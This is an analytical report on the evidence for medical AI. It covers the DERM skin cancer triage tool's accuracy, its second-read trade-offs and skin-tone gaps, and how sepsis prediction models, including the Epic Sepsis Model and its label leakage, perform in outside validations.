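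Their trust kept the second read, in which reviewers checked 311 cases that DERM had diagnosed and sent 80 of the patients to a clinic. Thirty-five had biopsies, and four of the lesions that DERM had called benign were cancers: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, a type that rarely spreads. The second read therefore led to 20 extra appointments for each cancer it found. DERM had labelled three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch. These patients did see a dermatologist, but they might have had to wait at a hospital that gave that label low priority.

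NICE's external assessors estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. In *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, Skin Analytics estimates that going without it saves about 900 dermatologist appointments per 10,000 referrals. If 6% of those referrals are cancers and DERM can assess three-quarters of them, the second read would catch 13 or 14 more cancers, using roughly 65 appointments for each. Those appointments could instead go to patients with severe psoriasis or with cancers still in the queue, so dropping the second read isn't obviously reckless. But it does conflict with what people say they want. In a UK study of more than 2,300 patients, GPs and members of the public, reported in the University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026), all three groups cared most about avoiding missed cancers, and GPs cared most of all.

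### Why discharge and referral need different evidence

Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 77%, close to the pooled results of Salinas and colleagues for AI on dermoscopic images. The table shows its results for 10,000 people in a specialist clinic where 20% of the lesions are cancer and in a walk-in check where 2% are.

| Per 10,000 people tested | 20% have cancer | 2% have cancer |
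|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 1,740 | 174 |
| False alarms | 1,840 | 2,254 |
| Cancers cleared by mistake | 260 | 26 |
| Healthy people cleared | 6,160 | 7,546 |
| Share of flagged people with cancer | 49% | 7% |
| Share of cleared people with cancer | 4% | 0.3% |

An autonomous discharge relies on the figures in the last row. In the specialist clinic, one in 25 of the people sent home would have cancer, which no hospital should accept. At the walk-in check, it would be about one in 290. The system misses the same 13% of cancers in both places, and the walk-in figure is lower mostly because fewer of the people tested there have cancer.

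Positive predictive value is the measure that matters for autonomous referral. About half the flagged patients in the specialist clinic have cancer, so sending them all straight for biopsy would be defensible. At the walk-in check, 13 out of 14 flagged patients don't have cancer. Giving each of them a clinic visit or a biopsy would lengthen the queue that the system was supposed to shorten, though this many false positives may be tolerable if referral only means that a dermatologist glances at a photograph.

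DERM's makers dealt with the discharge problem by choosing thresholds meant to catch at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and accepting more false alarms. They now advertise the result as a rule-out rate. NHS England's South East region is introducing DERM at all 18 of its trusts from autumn 2026, covering another nine million people (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). In the company's monitoring data, 99.5% of DERM's all-clears were correct.

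On the urgent pathway, 6% of patients have cancer, so sending everyone home unseen would be right 94% of the time, and 99.5% is less impressive than it looks. That figure also doesn't distinguish DERM from a dermatologist. Applied to 10,000 urgent referrals, the DERM-003 results imply that DERM's all-clears would be right 99.4% of the time and an in-person dermatologist's 99.5%. DERM would miss 24 cancers and the dermatologist 37, but the dermatologist would clear about 7,300 people and DERM only about 4,250. Everyone DERM doesn't clear still needs a dermatologist. Stanciuc also cites a 2024 white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, in which DERM's all-clears for melanoma were right 99.8% of the time and those of in-person dermatologists 98.9%. Interpreting that comparison also requires knowing how many people each cleared.

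The right-hand column applies more as these tools move out of hospitals. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared DermaSensor, a handheld device for doctors who aren't dermatologists. It shines light into a lesion and analyses what scatters back, and it has high sensitivity but low specificity. A negative result can be quite reassuring, but most positive results in a family practice will be false alarms, so the device is better suited to helping a doctor who is already worried than to screening everyone with a mole. In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a version of DERM that works from an ordinary smartphone picture without the dermoscopic lens and has European certification to give autonomous results. The company wants it in GP surgeries and pharmacies. DERM's record in hospitals does not transfer directly to those settings, because the images and the people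 are different.

### Skin tone

Doctors usually record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, very pale skin that always burns, to type VI, the darkest. Image collections contain few pictures of types V and VI, and in 2022 Daneshjou and colleagues tested how this affects algorithms in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*. They assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images set, which pairs photographs of lesions with biopsy results and deliberately includes many patients with dark skin. Existing algorithms did much worse on it than in their original tests, and worse on dark skin than on light skin. Retraining them on some of the diverse images closed the gap between skin tones, which suggests that missing training data caused much of the problem. Dermatologists were also less accurate on dark skin, which matters for training because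 their opinions are often used as labels.

Studies of DERM have included few people with dark skin, so they provide little evidence on whether it shares this weakness. According to NICE, nobody in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% of the people in the study by Marsden and colleagues did. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for 94 lesions on skin of types V and VI. These included one basal cell carcinoma, one very early cancer confined to the skin's surface layer and one actinic keratosis, and DERM referred all three. NICE's assessors noted that newer company data also showed no missed cancers in these groups, but the committee thought the numbers were too small to be conclusive.

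A little arithmetic shows how small. If a system's true sensitivity is $s$, the chance that it catches $n$ cancers in a row is $s^n$. A system with 95% sensitivity would have a run of 59 without a miss about 5% of the time:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$$

Even if an AI detects every cancer in a test, the test must include about 59 cancers to show with 95% confidence that the AI's sensitivity is above 95%. With only one or two cancers, a perfect score is compatible with almost any sensitivity.

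Skin Analytics argues that health professionals are also less accurate on dark skin, and that Black and Asian patients more often end up on slow, non-urgent waiting lists as a result. The human check that NICE requires can still help, because it applies only to patients whom DERM would discharge, so it can turn a discharge into a referral but never the reverse. A poor reviewer may therefore add false alarms but can't dismiss a cancer that DERM has flagged. Skin Analytics says its platform can automatically route patients who need this check to a clinician, typically 2% to 4% of the total.

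The routing depends on staff having recorded the patient's skin type. At Birmingham, they left it blank for 63% of lesions in the first phase, when recording it was optional, and for 35% in the second. DERM also can't assess lesions on the palms and soles, which make up a larger share of skin lesions in Black and Asian patients, so these patients benefit less from any time it saves.

In March 2026 NICE revised its list of the evidence it still needs. Accuracy on skin types V and VI remained essential, as did the effect on workload and waiting times, since patients whom DERM removes from the urgent queue may join the routine one instead. NICE downgraded the comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of teledermatology to helpful but not essential, and its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) now describes the existing evidence on this as good but indirect.

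An independent study, Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM*, should supply some of the rest. It will use the routine records of at least 200,000 adults at up to 16 trusts, half of them on pathways with DERM and half without, and will compare results across skin tones. It isn't randomised, so differences between hospitals could be mistaken for effects of the software. It was still being set up when the South East rollout was about to begin. It may also include too few cancers in Black and Asian people. At a cancer rate of 6%, the 100,000 patients on DERM pathways would have about 6,000 cancers. Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people, so they would have fewer than 30 of those cancers, about half the number needed to establish 95% sensitivity even if DERM caught every one. Recruiting trusts with more diverse populations would help, and so would pooling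 the results with those from other countries.

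## Predicting sepsis from intensive care records

A sepsis predictor estimates whether a patient who doesn't have sepsis yet will develop it within hours. A skin classifier instead judges a lesion that already exists, and a biopsy can soon show whether the classifier was right. Early warning of sepsis could matter a great deal. *A targeted real-time early warning score (TREWScore) for septic shock* (Henry, Hager and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, in which mortality rose by 7.6% for every hour that treatment was delayed. Most sepsis predictors use records from intensive care units, where sepsis is common and staff measure patients constantly.

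### From measurements to an alarm

*Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (Moor, Bennet and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical model. Every hour it receives 59 vital signs and laboratory values and four fixed facts about the patient. It scores the risk that sepsis will begin within six hours, and an alarm sounds if the score crosses a threshold. Blood pressure and heart rate contributed most to the scores, and low pressure and a fast pulse raised them.

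Blood tests happen much less often than once an hour, so developers have to fill the gaps. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) filled each gap with the patient's last known value, or with the average from the training data if there wasn't one. They also marked whether each value was a real measurement.

The formula behind TREWScore, the model of Henry and colleagues, is a fairly simple way to turn measurements into a risk:

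$$\lambda(t \mid X) = \lambda_0(t)\, e^{\beta \cdot X}$$

Here $X$ is the list of the patient's measurements at time $t$, and $\beta$ is a list of weights. The baseline risk, $\lambda_0(t)$, is the same for everyone, and the weighted measurements scale it up or down. The training algorithm started with 54 candidate measurements and kept 27.

Moor and colleagues' main model is a neural network that can use the whole sequence of a patient's hourly measurements. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, explain why this might help. A patient who is getting worse and one who is recovering can have identical measurements at some moment, and a model that uses only those measurements will give both the same score.

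Developers also have to decide which data to withhold from the model. Moor and colleagues left out antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), because a model with these data might flag sepsis only after a clinician had started treating it. But a doctor may order a blood test because she is worried about a patient, and Moor and colleagues found that the pattern of laboratory testing was itself informative. A raised score may therefore still partly reflect the doctor's own concern.

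Sokol and colleagues describe the worse mistake of giving the model a laboratory result as soon as a nurse takes the sample. The laboratory reports the result later, so a model tested this way has used information that was not yet available.

### How the label changes the result

Moor and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition and dated onset to the hour when the SOFA score rose. They then labelled as positive every hour from six hours before onset to 24 hours after it, so that training also penalised the model for missing sepsis that had already begun.

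An alarm that precedes onset on this definition doesn't necessarily precede the clinicians' suspicion of infection. The rise in SOFA can come up to 24 hours after staff first suspect an infection, so an alarm four hours before onset could sound 20 hours after a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics. In other patients, SOFA rises first, and the alarm sounds before staff suspect an infection. The average lead time over onset doesn't distinguish between these cases.

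Some databases contain no cultures, so Moor and colleagues inferred infection in those from repeated doses of antibiotics. They could apply both this rule and the culture-based one to records from a Boston hospital. The overlap was 69%, so almost a third of the suspected infections found by either rule were not found by the other.

Even with the label fixed, the AUC depends on which predictions researchers score. Do and colleagues applied one network to intensive care records from Berlin. The AUC was 0.67 when they scored every hourly prediction of whether sepsis would begin within six hours, and 0.61 when they scored only one prediction per patient, made exactly six hours before onset. They prefer the hourly version because nobody on a ward knows in advance when onset will be, or can pick out the prediction made six hours before it.

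Patients without sepsis have no onset time, so researchers must also choose a cutoff time for their records. If they use the last hours before discharge, the task becomes easier, because most of these patients are recovering by then. When Do and colleagues instead took the cutoff from a septic patient's stay, the AUC of the single six-hour prediction fell by 0.14 on Boston records.

Predictions closer to onset are usually more accurate, but they leave less time to act. The AUC for hourly predictions in Boston rose from 0.84 with a six-hour window to 0.87 with a one-hour window. The Boston AUC also stayed high when Do and colleagues tested horizons of up to 100 hours. They suspect the model was partly detecting general poor health, or habits specific to that hospital, rather than sepsis.

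### A decade of tests on past records

Nemati and colleagues (2018) introduced another well-known model, the Artificial Intelligence Sepsis Expert, in *An Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Accurate Prediction of Sepsis*. Goh, Wang and colleagues (2021) presented SERA, also well known, in *Artificial intelligence in sepsis early prediction and diagnosis using unstructured data*. The AUCs in the table are not directly comparable because the models predicted different things over different periods.

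| Study | Records | Prediction | AUC | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | 16,234 patients, Boston | Septic shock at any later point in the stay | 0.83 | A warning score and a screening rule |
| Nemati and colleagues | About 27,000 patients at Emory and 42,000 in Boston | Sepsis-3 within 4 to 12 hours | 0.83–0.85 | No clinicians |
| Goh and colleagues | 5,317 patients, Singapore | Transfer to intensive care with sepsis within 4 to 48 hours | 0.87–0.94 | Four scores, and doctors' test orders |
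| Moor and colleagues | 156,309 stays in Switzerland, the Netherlands and the US | Sepsis-3 within 6 hours | 0.85 at home, 0.76 elsewhere | Five scores and other algorithms |
| Do and colleagues | 67,056 stays in Boston and 40,132 in Berlin | Sepsis-3 within 6 hours | 0.84 in Boston, 0.67 in Berlin | A simpler statistical model |

TREWScore identified 85% of the patients who developed septic shock, a median of 28 hours before onset. Two-thirds of those it identified were flagged before they had any sepsis-related organ dysfunction. Its specificity was 67%, and about 15% of the test patients developed shock, so roughly three in ten flagged patients developed it. The median lead time overstates how useful the alarms were. Any alarm before shock counted as a success, and a quarter of the successful ones came at least 94 hours early. Do and colleagues doubt that an alarm more than 12 hours ahead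 would prompt any specific action.

If a patient with severe sepsis receives fluids and never goes into shock, either the alarm was false or the treatment worked, and no one can tell which from the records. Henry and colleagues dealt carefully with this problem, which affects all these studies, by leaving such patients out of the scoring. There were only 42 of them among 3,053 test patients, so excluding them hardly affects the results. But the problem grows once staff act on alarms, as they later did with TREWS, the hospital system developed from this work, because successful prevention then looks like a false alarm.

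Nemati and colleagues' model performed about equally well at Emory University's hospitals and in Boston. *Bug Wars*, a review of AI in sepsis, puts its specificity at only 63% to 67%. Nemati and colleagues conclude that the model can predict sepsis 4 to 12 hours "prior to clinical recognition", but they measured time to onset as defined by Sepsis-3, which can come after clinicians suspect an infection. Shashikumar and colleagues later built a neural network version, DeepAISE. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, it reached an AUC of 0.90 four hours ahead, with false alarm rates of 20% to 25%.

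By 2021, more than half of the studies on predicting sepsis in intensive care had used records from the same Boston hospital, so Moor and colleagues' international data were an advance. They set each model's threshold to catch 80% of septic patients and allowed only one alarm per stay. In the databases used for training, 39% of alarms were correct, and the median lead time before sepsis was 3.7 hours. When they combined models and tested them on a database that none had been trained on, 29% of alarms were correct and the median lead time fell to 1.75 hours. They adjusted these figures to a sepsis rate of 17%. At that rate, the figures imply that the share of non-septic patients with a false alarm rose from about 25% to 40%.

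The journal version, *Predicting sepsis using deep learning across international sites* (2023), used fewer admissions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* gives the journal version's internal AUC as 0.846 and its median lead time as 3.7 hours, so the main result barely changed.

Do and colleagues' Berlin test in 2026 showed a larger loss. Set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, their Boston-trained network raised 0.55 alarms per hour for each patient without sepsis and 0.74 for each patient with it. Silencing each patient's alarm for four hours after it sounded cut these rates to 0.14 and 0.18. Even then, a full 20-bed unit with no septic patients would have almost three alarms an hour. Do and colleagues call the rates plausible for intensive care but say that only a prospective study could show whether staff would accept them.

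Part of the drop may come from how sepsis was labelled. The Berlin records had no cultures, so Do and colleagues counted patients as having a suspected infection if they received antibiotics for at least three days. But the labelling is unlikely to explain the whole drop, given results elsewhere. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues found that intensive care models tend to become less reliable at new hospitals, and the AUC of their Boston-trained sepsis models fell by 0.07 to 0.10 on Swiss, Dutch and other American records. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, also did poorly in an outside test.

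### The missing comparison with clinicians

Most of these studies compared a model with scoring systems. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) assign points for abnormal vital signs, so that staff know when to call for help. The others were SOFA, its three-item bedside version qSOFA, and SIRS, the four inflammation signs from the older definition of sepsis. Moor and colleagues tested their model against all five. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* compares a hospital model with SIRS, qSOFA, NEWS and three other algorithms. *Predicting sepsis onset in ICU using machine learning models* lists MEWS, SOFA, SIRS and another model, InSight, as comparators.

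These comparisons are useful to a hospital that already uses one of the scores to trigger alarms. TREWScore had an AUC of 0.83 against 0.73 for MEWS, and it caught more cases of shock than a common screening rule (85% against 74%) at a slightly higher specificity. SOFA is also harder to beat than it looks, because it forms part of the label and includes treatments that Moor and colleagues withheld from their model. But a nurse who has looked after a patient all night knows much more about them than a MEWS score captures, so outperforming the score does not show that a model outperforms clinicians.

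SERA is the exception, because Goh and colleagues compared it with doctors. They used records from 2015 to 2017 from a government hospital in Singapore. Patients counted as septic if they had a diagnosis code for sepsis and went to intensive care, and the time of that transfer was treated as the onset of sepsis. The algorithm received vital signs, test results, treatments and doctors' written notes. A text-mining program reduced each note to 100 numbers that measured how strongly the note matched topics such as symptoms, laboratory tests and treatment. Two statistical models then each estimated the risk of sepsis, and SERA averaged the two estimates.

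Goh and colleagues tested SERA on 1,595 later patients, of whom 87 had sepsis. It identified 78% of cases 48 hours before onset, compared with 53% for the doctors. Four hours before onset, the doctors identified 65%, still at least 21 percentage points behind SERA. SERA also had fewer false alarms at every interval, so a different choice of threshold can't explain its lead.

But Goh and colleagues inferred the doctors' predictions from their test orders rather than asking for them. A doctor counted as suspecting sepsis once she had ordered both a culture and a lactate test, which hospital practice required in suspected cases. A doctor who was worried but ordered only one of the tests counted as having missed the sepsis. A doctor who ordered both to rule out sepsis, or who treated an infection early enough that the patient never needed intensive care, counted as having raised a false alarm.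 Dating onset to the transfer to intensive care also places it late, since staff may have recognised sepsis on the ward and begun treatment before a bed became free.

SERA also depended on the doctors it outperformed. Adding their notes raised its AUC by 0.10 to 0.15 for predictions 12 to 48 hours ahead, which Goh and colleagues attribute to the doctors' judgement and their written assessments of each patient's outlook. So the result is better evidence that software can extract useful information from doctors' notes than that it is a better authority than they are. The headline figures also came from data that Goh and colleagues had artificially balanced between septic and non-septic notes. When the notes were left in their original proportions, only about 4% of SERA's 12-hour warnings were correct. The study did not validate SERA externally, and Goh and colleagues say that its main role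 is to complement clinical staff.

In a fairer test, researchers would ask doctors and nurses at the bedside, several times a day, how likely each patient was to develop sepsis within six hours, and compare their answers with the model's. They would still need a reference standard that didn't depend on what the same staff later ordered. Sokol and colleagues cite diagnostic error rates of 1% to 2% in visual specialties such as dermatology and around 15% in many other areas of medicine, so software may have more room to improve on clinicians in sepsis than in skin cancer. But the claim that it outperforms them currently has much weaker support in sepsis than in skin cancer. The sepsis studies rarely measured clinicians' accuracy, so they can't show the substantial lead that Jäger requires of an authority.

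### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of actions with the best long-term result, to choose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Their system sorted patients into 750 states and picked one of 25 dose combinations every four hours, with a reward if the patient survived for 90 days. They estimated that its choices were better on average than those of doctors, and found that mortality was lowest when doctors had given the doses it recommended. But no patient had been treated on its advice, so the estimate came from past patients, with the most weight going to those whose doctors had made the same choices as the system. If doctors had an even chance of agreeing with the system on each decision, only about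 one patient in 262,000 would match it on all 18 decisions in three days of care.

Gottesman and colleagues warned in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that such estimates can rest on very few patients. They also warned about confounding. Doctors give more drugs to sicker patients for reasons that the records may not contain, so a dose can look harmful when it was only a sign of how ill the patient was. Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense. Festor and colleagues, who included members of the original team, responded to safety concerns in 2022 by defining four kinds of hazardous dosing decision. The original system made fewer hazardous decisions than doctors in three of the four categories, and a retrained version was safer still. These results also came from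 stored records. Finding out whether the system treats sepsis better than doctors would take a trial in which some patients receive the doses it recommends.

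## The Epic Sepsis Model and its outside tests

The Epic Sepsis Model reached hundreds of hospitals before outsiders had published much about how well it worked, while few of the sepsis models that researchers have tested on past records reached a hospital ward. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells electronic health records, and the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts the company's share of US hospitals and health systems at 56%. Epic released the model in 2018, and by 2021 the model had 170 customers, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare.

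The model is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each item of a patient's data by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. "Penalised" means the training procedure discourages large weights, which makes the model less likely to pick up chance patterns. Epic developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three unnamed health care organisations. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8.

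Hospitals that kept their records in Epic's software already had the data the model needed, which presumably made it easy to adopt. Independent evidence of its performance was harder to find. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers who later tested the model complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents" for products of this kind.

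### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) described their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, as the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, although Epic pointed to earlier research with better results. They studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as septic if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis, two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction, with the signs appearing within six hours of each other. By this standard, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

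The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, so the sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 septic stays. Its specificity was 83%, which sounds decent, but sepsis was too rare for that to be enough:

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{0.33 \times 0.07}{0.33 \times 0.07 + 0.17 \times 0.93} \approx 0.13$$

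In every 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 would involve sepsis, and the Epic Sepsis Model would flag 23 of them. It would also flag 158 of the 930 stays without sepsis, so about 13% of its alerts would be correct. Using the exact prevalence of 6.6% instead of 7% gives 12%. Even a model that caught all 70 cases would be wrong in about seven out of ten alerts if it also flagged those 158 stays.

Over the study period, the model flagged an average of about 22 new patients a day, of whom two or three had sepsis or would develop it. Most of these two or three were already getting treatment. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, which Healthcare Innovation (2021) defines as antibiotics given before sepsis or within three hours after it. That is roughly four patients a week, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

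Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that the researchers tested a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic said a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and that in live use the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed.

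The last point is Epic's best. If a nurse could dismiss a false alert in a minute, 38 alerts for each late-treated patient might be acceptable. But the software rescores patients all day, and the figure of 38 counts each flagged stay only once, so staff may see more than 38 alerts. The complaint about the threshold is weaker, because Michigan's own operations committee had chosen 6 for the hospital's alerts, and the low AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold makes alerts more reliable. In an Epic report cited by Aquino, the tool's positive predictive value rises from 16% at a low threshold to 50% at a high one. But EHRIntelligence reports that when researchers compared the tool with other screening criteria, they found that higher thresholds missed too many cases and made late detection worse.

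Much of the gap between Epic's AUC and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the university that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition had little clinical value. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which they don't need a model to tell them.

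### Scores that follow the doctor

Suppose a woman comes to hospital with an infection that is turning into sepsis:

- **09:00.** She has a fever and a fast pulse. Her score is 3.
- **10:00.** A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics.
- **10:15.** The model recalculates her score with the new orders in her record. It rises to 8, and an alert goes out.
- **10:55.** Her blood pressure drops, and she meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

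A researcher who compares the alert with the formal criteria will record a correct prediction, made 40 minutes early, even though the alert came 15 minutes after the doctor acted. Suppose another patient has the same illness, but the doctor doesn't notice it and orders nothing. The score stays at 3, so the patient who most needed an alert doesn't get one. A model like this can be accurate across a whole hospital and still add almost nothing, because it is accurate only about patients whom someone is already treating.

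*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Epic's model had this problem. The study used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point. The researchers took the highest score in each stay and repeated the analysis with earlier and earlier cutoffs.

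| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after sepsis had begun, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts sepsis. The second is close to the 0.63 from 2021, but it isn't independent confirmation because the hospital was the same and the dates overlapped. The positive predictive value in the last row is about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so staff would have done as well by picking patients at random.

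Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage, meaning that the model's inputs contain information about the answer. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score directly. The AUC was 0.61 for scores from before any order for fluids, but 0.53 for scores from before any blood culture. Doctors often order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so you would expect this pattern if the score were picking up their suspicion. In a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said the team suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

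Borrowing from clinicians explains only part of the fall. An earlier cutoff also leaves the model with less data, and the patient may not look very ill yet. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. More than half of Epic's drop may therefore just reflect how hard it is to predict sepsis early. The remaining 0.06 is a better estimate of how much the score borrowed than the full drop, though a rough one, because nurses' assessments can also reflect worry about a patient.

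The cutoff also made clinicians look quick to suspect sepsis, because any one order counted as suspicion. The first order was a lactate test in 47% of septic stays, and a doctor may order one without having sepsis in mind. In the SERA study, suspicion required both a culture and a lactate test, which made the doctors look slow. Kamran and colleagues may therefore have counted some patients as recognised before anyone suspected sepsis, and an alert could have helped those patients.

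Still, the result matters for whether a clinician should defer to the score. If her own order for a blood culture has raised it, treating the alert as a second opinion and becoming more confident would count her suspicion twice. She would also be wrong to take a low score as reassurance about a patient for whom nobody has ordered anything. The alert could be news to a pharmacist or senior nurse who hasn't seen the order, but it would partly reflect the doctor's judgement.

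Epic responded to this study, also in Becker's Hospital Review, by saying that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes. An AUC calculated from stored scores can't confirm or refute that claim, because it is about live care. The model's accuracy varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the reasons, which covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters.

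### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic replaced the billing codes with the Sepsis-3 definition, and a hospital can now retrain the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the new version at four US health systems, reports these figures from Epic.

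Two other groups ran the model on patients from 2024 without showing staff the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) retrained it for nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's standard version at three hospitals around Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint). The table gives results per hospital encounter, with Sepsis-3 as the reference standard.

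| Study | Encounters | AUC | Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

These results agree with the AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reports for the new version. Tuttle and colleagues also cite an earlier test on 35,076 emergency department encounters, with an AUC of 0.90. The new version is better than the old one, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients at the four health systems.

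The new version also depends much less on clinicians having acted first. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. At Michigan, the new version scored 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the old one on a similar test, although the newer study also included emergency patients who were never admitted. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the health system. At the Oregon site, though, about a quarter of correct alerts came no earlier than the first order.

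Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy under the Sepsis-3 definition when they used only the scores up to the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. Using only the scores up to the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, but raised another measure that gives more weight to how often alarms are right. So the charge of label leakage applies mainly to the first version of the model.

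The high AUCs partly reflect easy patients. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Ranking someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia raises the AUC without helping anybody. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the ones a doctor might be unsure about, the AUC was 0.75. The definition of sepsis also mattered, since the same scores had an AUC of 0.94 under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance.

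Most alerts are still false. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the new version raised no alert for 96% of patients without sepsis, yet only one alert in five was right, because fewer than 2% of the patients had sepsis. Those figures count each encounter once, but staff receive repeated alerts. For each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, staff at the four health systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

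Tuttle and colleagues show how much the model's measured accuracy depends on the counting method. Their AUC of 0.86 uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for septic patients and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. This method ignores false alarms in septic patients more than eight hours before onset, and patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for false alarms. When the researchers instead checked for each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

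Hospitals can mute repeat alerts to reduce alarm rates, as Do and colleagues did in Berlin. Wong, Currey and colleagues also recommend muting. They found that muting for eight hours after each alert substantially cut the total, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the same rule lowered the hourly AUC to 0.53. They attribute this to early false alarms, which often silence later, correct ones in patients who are about to become septic. They studied one hospital group using a model that nobody had tuned to its patients, so the loss may be smaller elsewhere, but a hospital should check for it before turning muting on.

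An alert can also precede the formal onset of sepsis and still come too late to change what a good doctor would do. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The new version's correct alerts came a median of 3.4 hours before onset in Dutta and colleagues' study and two hours before it in Tuttle and colleagues'. Clinicians on a busy ward are probably slower than those in the survey, because noticing one patient among many is harder than reading a tidy vignette.

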